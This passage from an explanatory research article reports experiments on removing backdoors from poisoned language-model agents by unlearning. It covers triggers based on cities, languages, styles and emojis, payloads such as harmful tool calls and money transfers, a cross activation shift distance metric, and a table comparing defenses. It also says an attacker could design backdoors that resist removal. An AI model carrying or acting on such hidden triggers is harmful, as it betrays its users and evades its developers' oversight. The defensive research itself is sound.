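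| Backdoors in each agent | Agents tested | Other backdoors disabled by unlearning one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 of 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 of 36 |
| Total | 9 | 52 of 60 |

The nine agents contained 27 backdoors between them. The total is 60 because the researchers unlearned each backdoor separately, starting again from the same poisoned agent, and checked all the others each time.

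Unlearning a city, language or formal-style trigger nearly always disabled the other backdoors, but unlearning the network-address trigger was less effective. In one agent, a backdoor that sent money in response to French requests still worked every time afterwards. A developer who finds and removes one trigger has probably disabled the other backdoors too, but can't assume that the agent is safe.

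### Does unlearning spread in other models?

Bouger and colleagues broadly agree that unlearning one backdoor also disables others. They studied six models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. Their experiment most resembles the one with a known trigger, because they unlearned one of several backdoors already in the model. In the larger Llama model, unlearning any one of the triggers for German, capitals or lower case also disabled the trigger for French. Scores on three general benchmarks stayed within about one point of the backdoored model's.

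The exceptions were backdoors that made a model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Unlearning other kinds of backdoor hardly affected these. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of language or style does.

Harmful tool calls in the Qwen3 agents usually didn't resist removal in the same way, even though a tool call is also a fairly exact piece of text. This is possibly because all the agents' poisoned traces followed a similar routine, in which the agent announced a trigger and then acted. Unlearning one backdoor may have taught the agent to drop that routine. A real attacker's backdoor might not follow the same routine as the defender's, so unlearning the defender's might not remove it.

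Bouger and colleagues face a similar problem, since most of their triggers were three unusual words. They replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis and tested it with the French backdoor. Unlearning the owl trigger noticeably weakened the French backdoor, but unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the owl backdoor. They tested only one pair, and those two backdoors had little effect on each other to begin with.

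The Gaperon models provide evidence that unlearning one backdoor can weaken others from an earlier stage of training. Their French and German backdoors come from pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. Unlearning the later backdoor triggered by lower-case text also weakened the two older ones. A defender who plants a backdoor in order to unlearn it would want a similar effect, but would have to choose a backdoor that happened to produce it.

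### Why one removal can cause another

Bouger and colleagues compared how different removals changed a model. For each attention head or MLP layer k, let dᵢ(k) be the average change in its activity after the model unlearns backdoor i. They measured the difference between two removals as

CASD = |dᵢ(1) − dⱼ(1)| + |dᵢ(2) − dⱼ(2)| + …

Cross activation shift distance (CASD) is used to test whether removing backdoor i also removes backdoor j. It is calculated on prompts that contain j's trigger. A low value means that unlearning i changed each part of the model by about as much as unlearning j directly would have.

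Backdoors tended to stop working when this distance became small. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success rate was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in Gaperon. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. The success rate often stayed high until the distance shrank to a certain level, then fell sharply.

The correlation doesn't prove that similar changes caused the removal. Once a backdoor stops working, the model's activity on the trigger will naturally look more like that of a model that unlearned the backdoor directly. A defender also can't use the measure to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires prompts with its trigger.

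Bouger and colleagues propose planting controlled backdoors during pretraining and unlearning them later, which they compare to vaccination. They acknowledge that an attacker could respond by designing a backdoor that takes very different changes to remove.

### Choosing between the methods

The results of these experiments differ partly because the methods act on the trigger in different ways.

| Method | What happens to the attacker's trigger | What the developer needs |
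|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | The data don't contain it, so any weakening is a side effect | Clean data |
| Resetting and retraining layers | The developer discards many of the weights that connect it to the payload | The original weights and a clean version of the dataset |
| Unlearning a known trigger | The data pair it with correct behaviour | The trigger |
| Planting and unlearning another backdoor | The data don't contain it, but the model may learn to ignore it along with the planted trigger | Data for the planted backdoor |

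A developer who trusts the original weights and has clean data can avoid the problem by training again from those weights, so repairing the poisoned model offers little benefit. Without trusted original weights, and when the trigger is unknown, experiments support planting and then unlearning a second backdoor more strongly than fine-tuning on clean data. But the researchers could confirm that the original backdoor was gone only because they knew its trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test, and the repaired agent may be one of the minority in which the backdoor still works.
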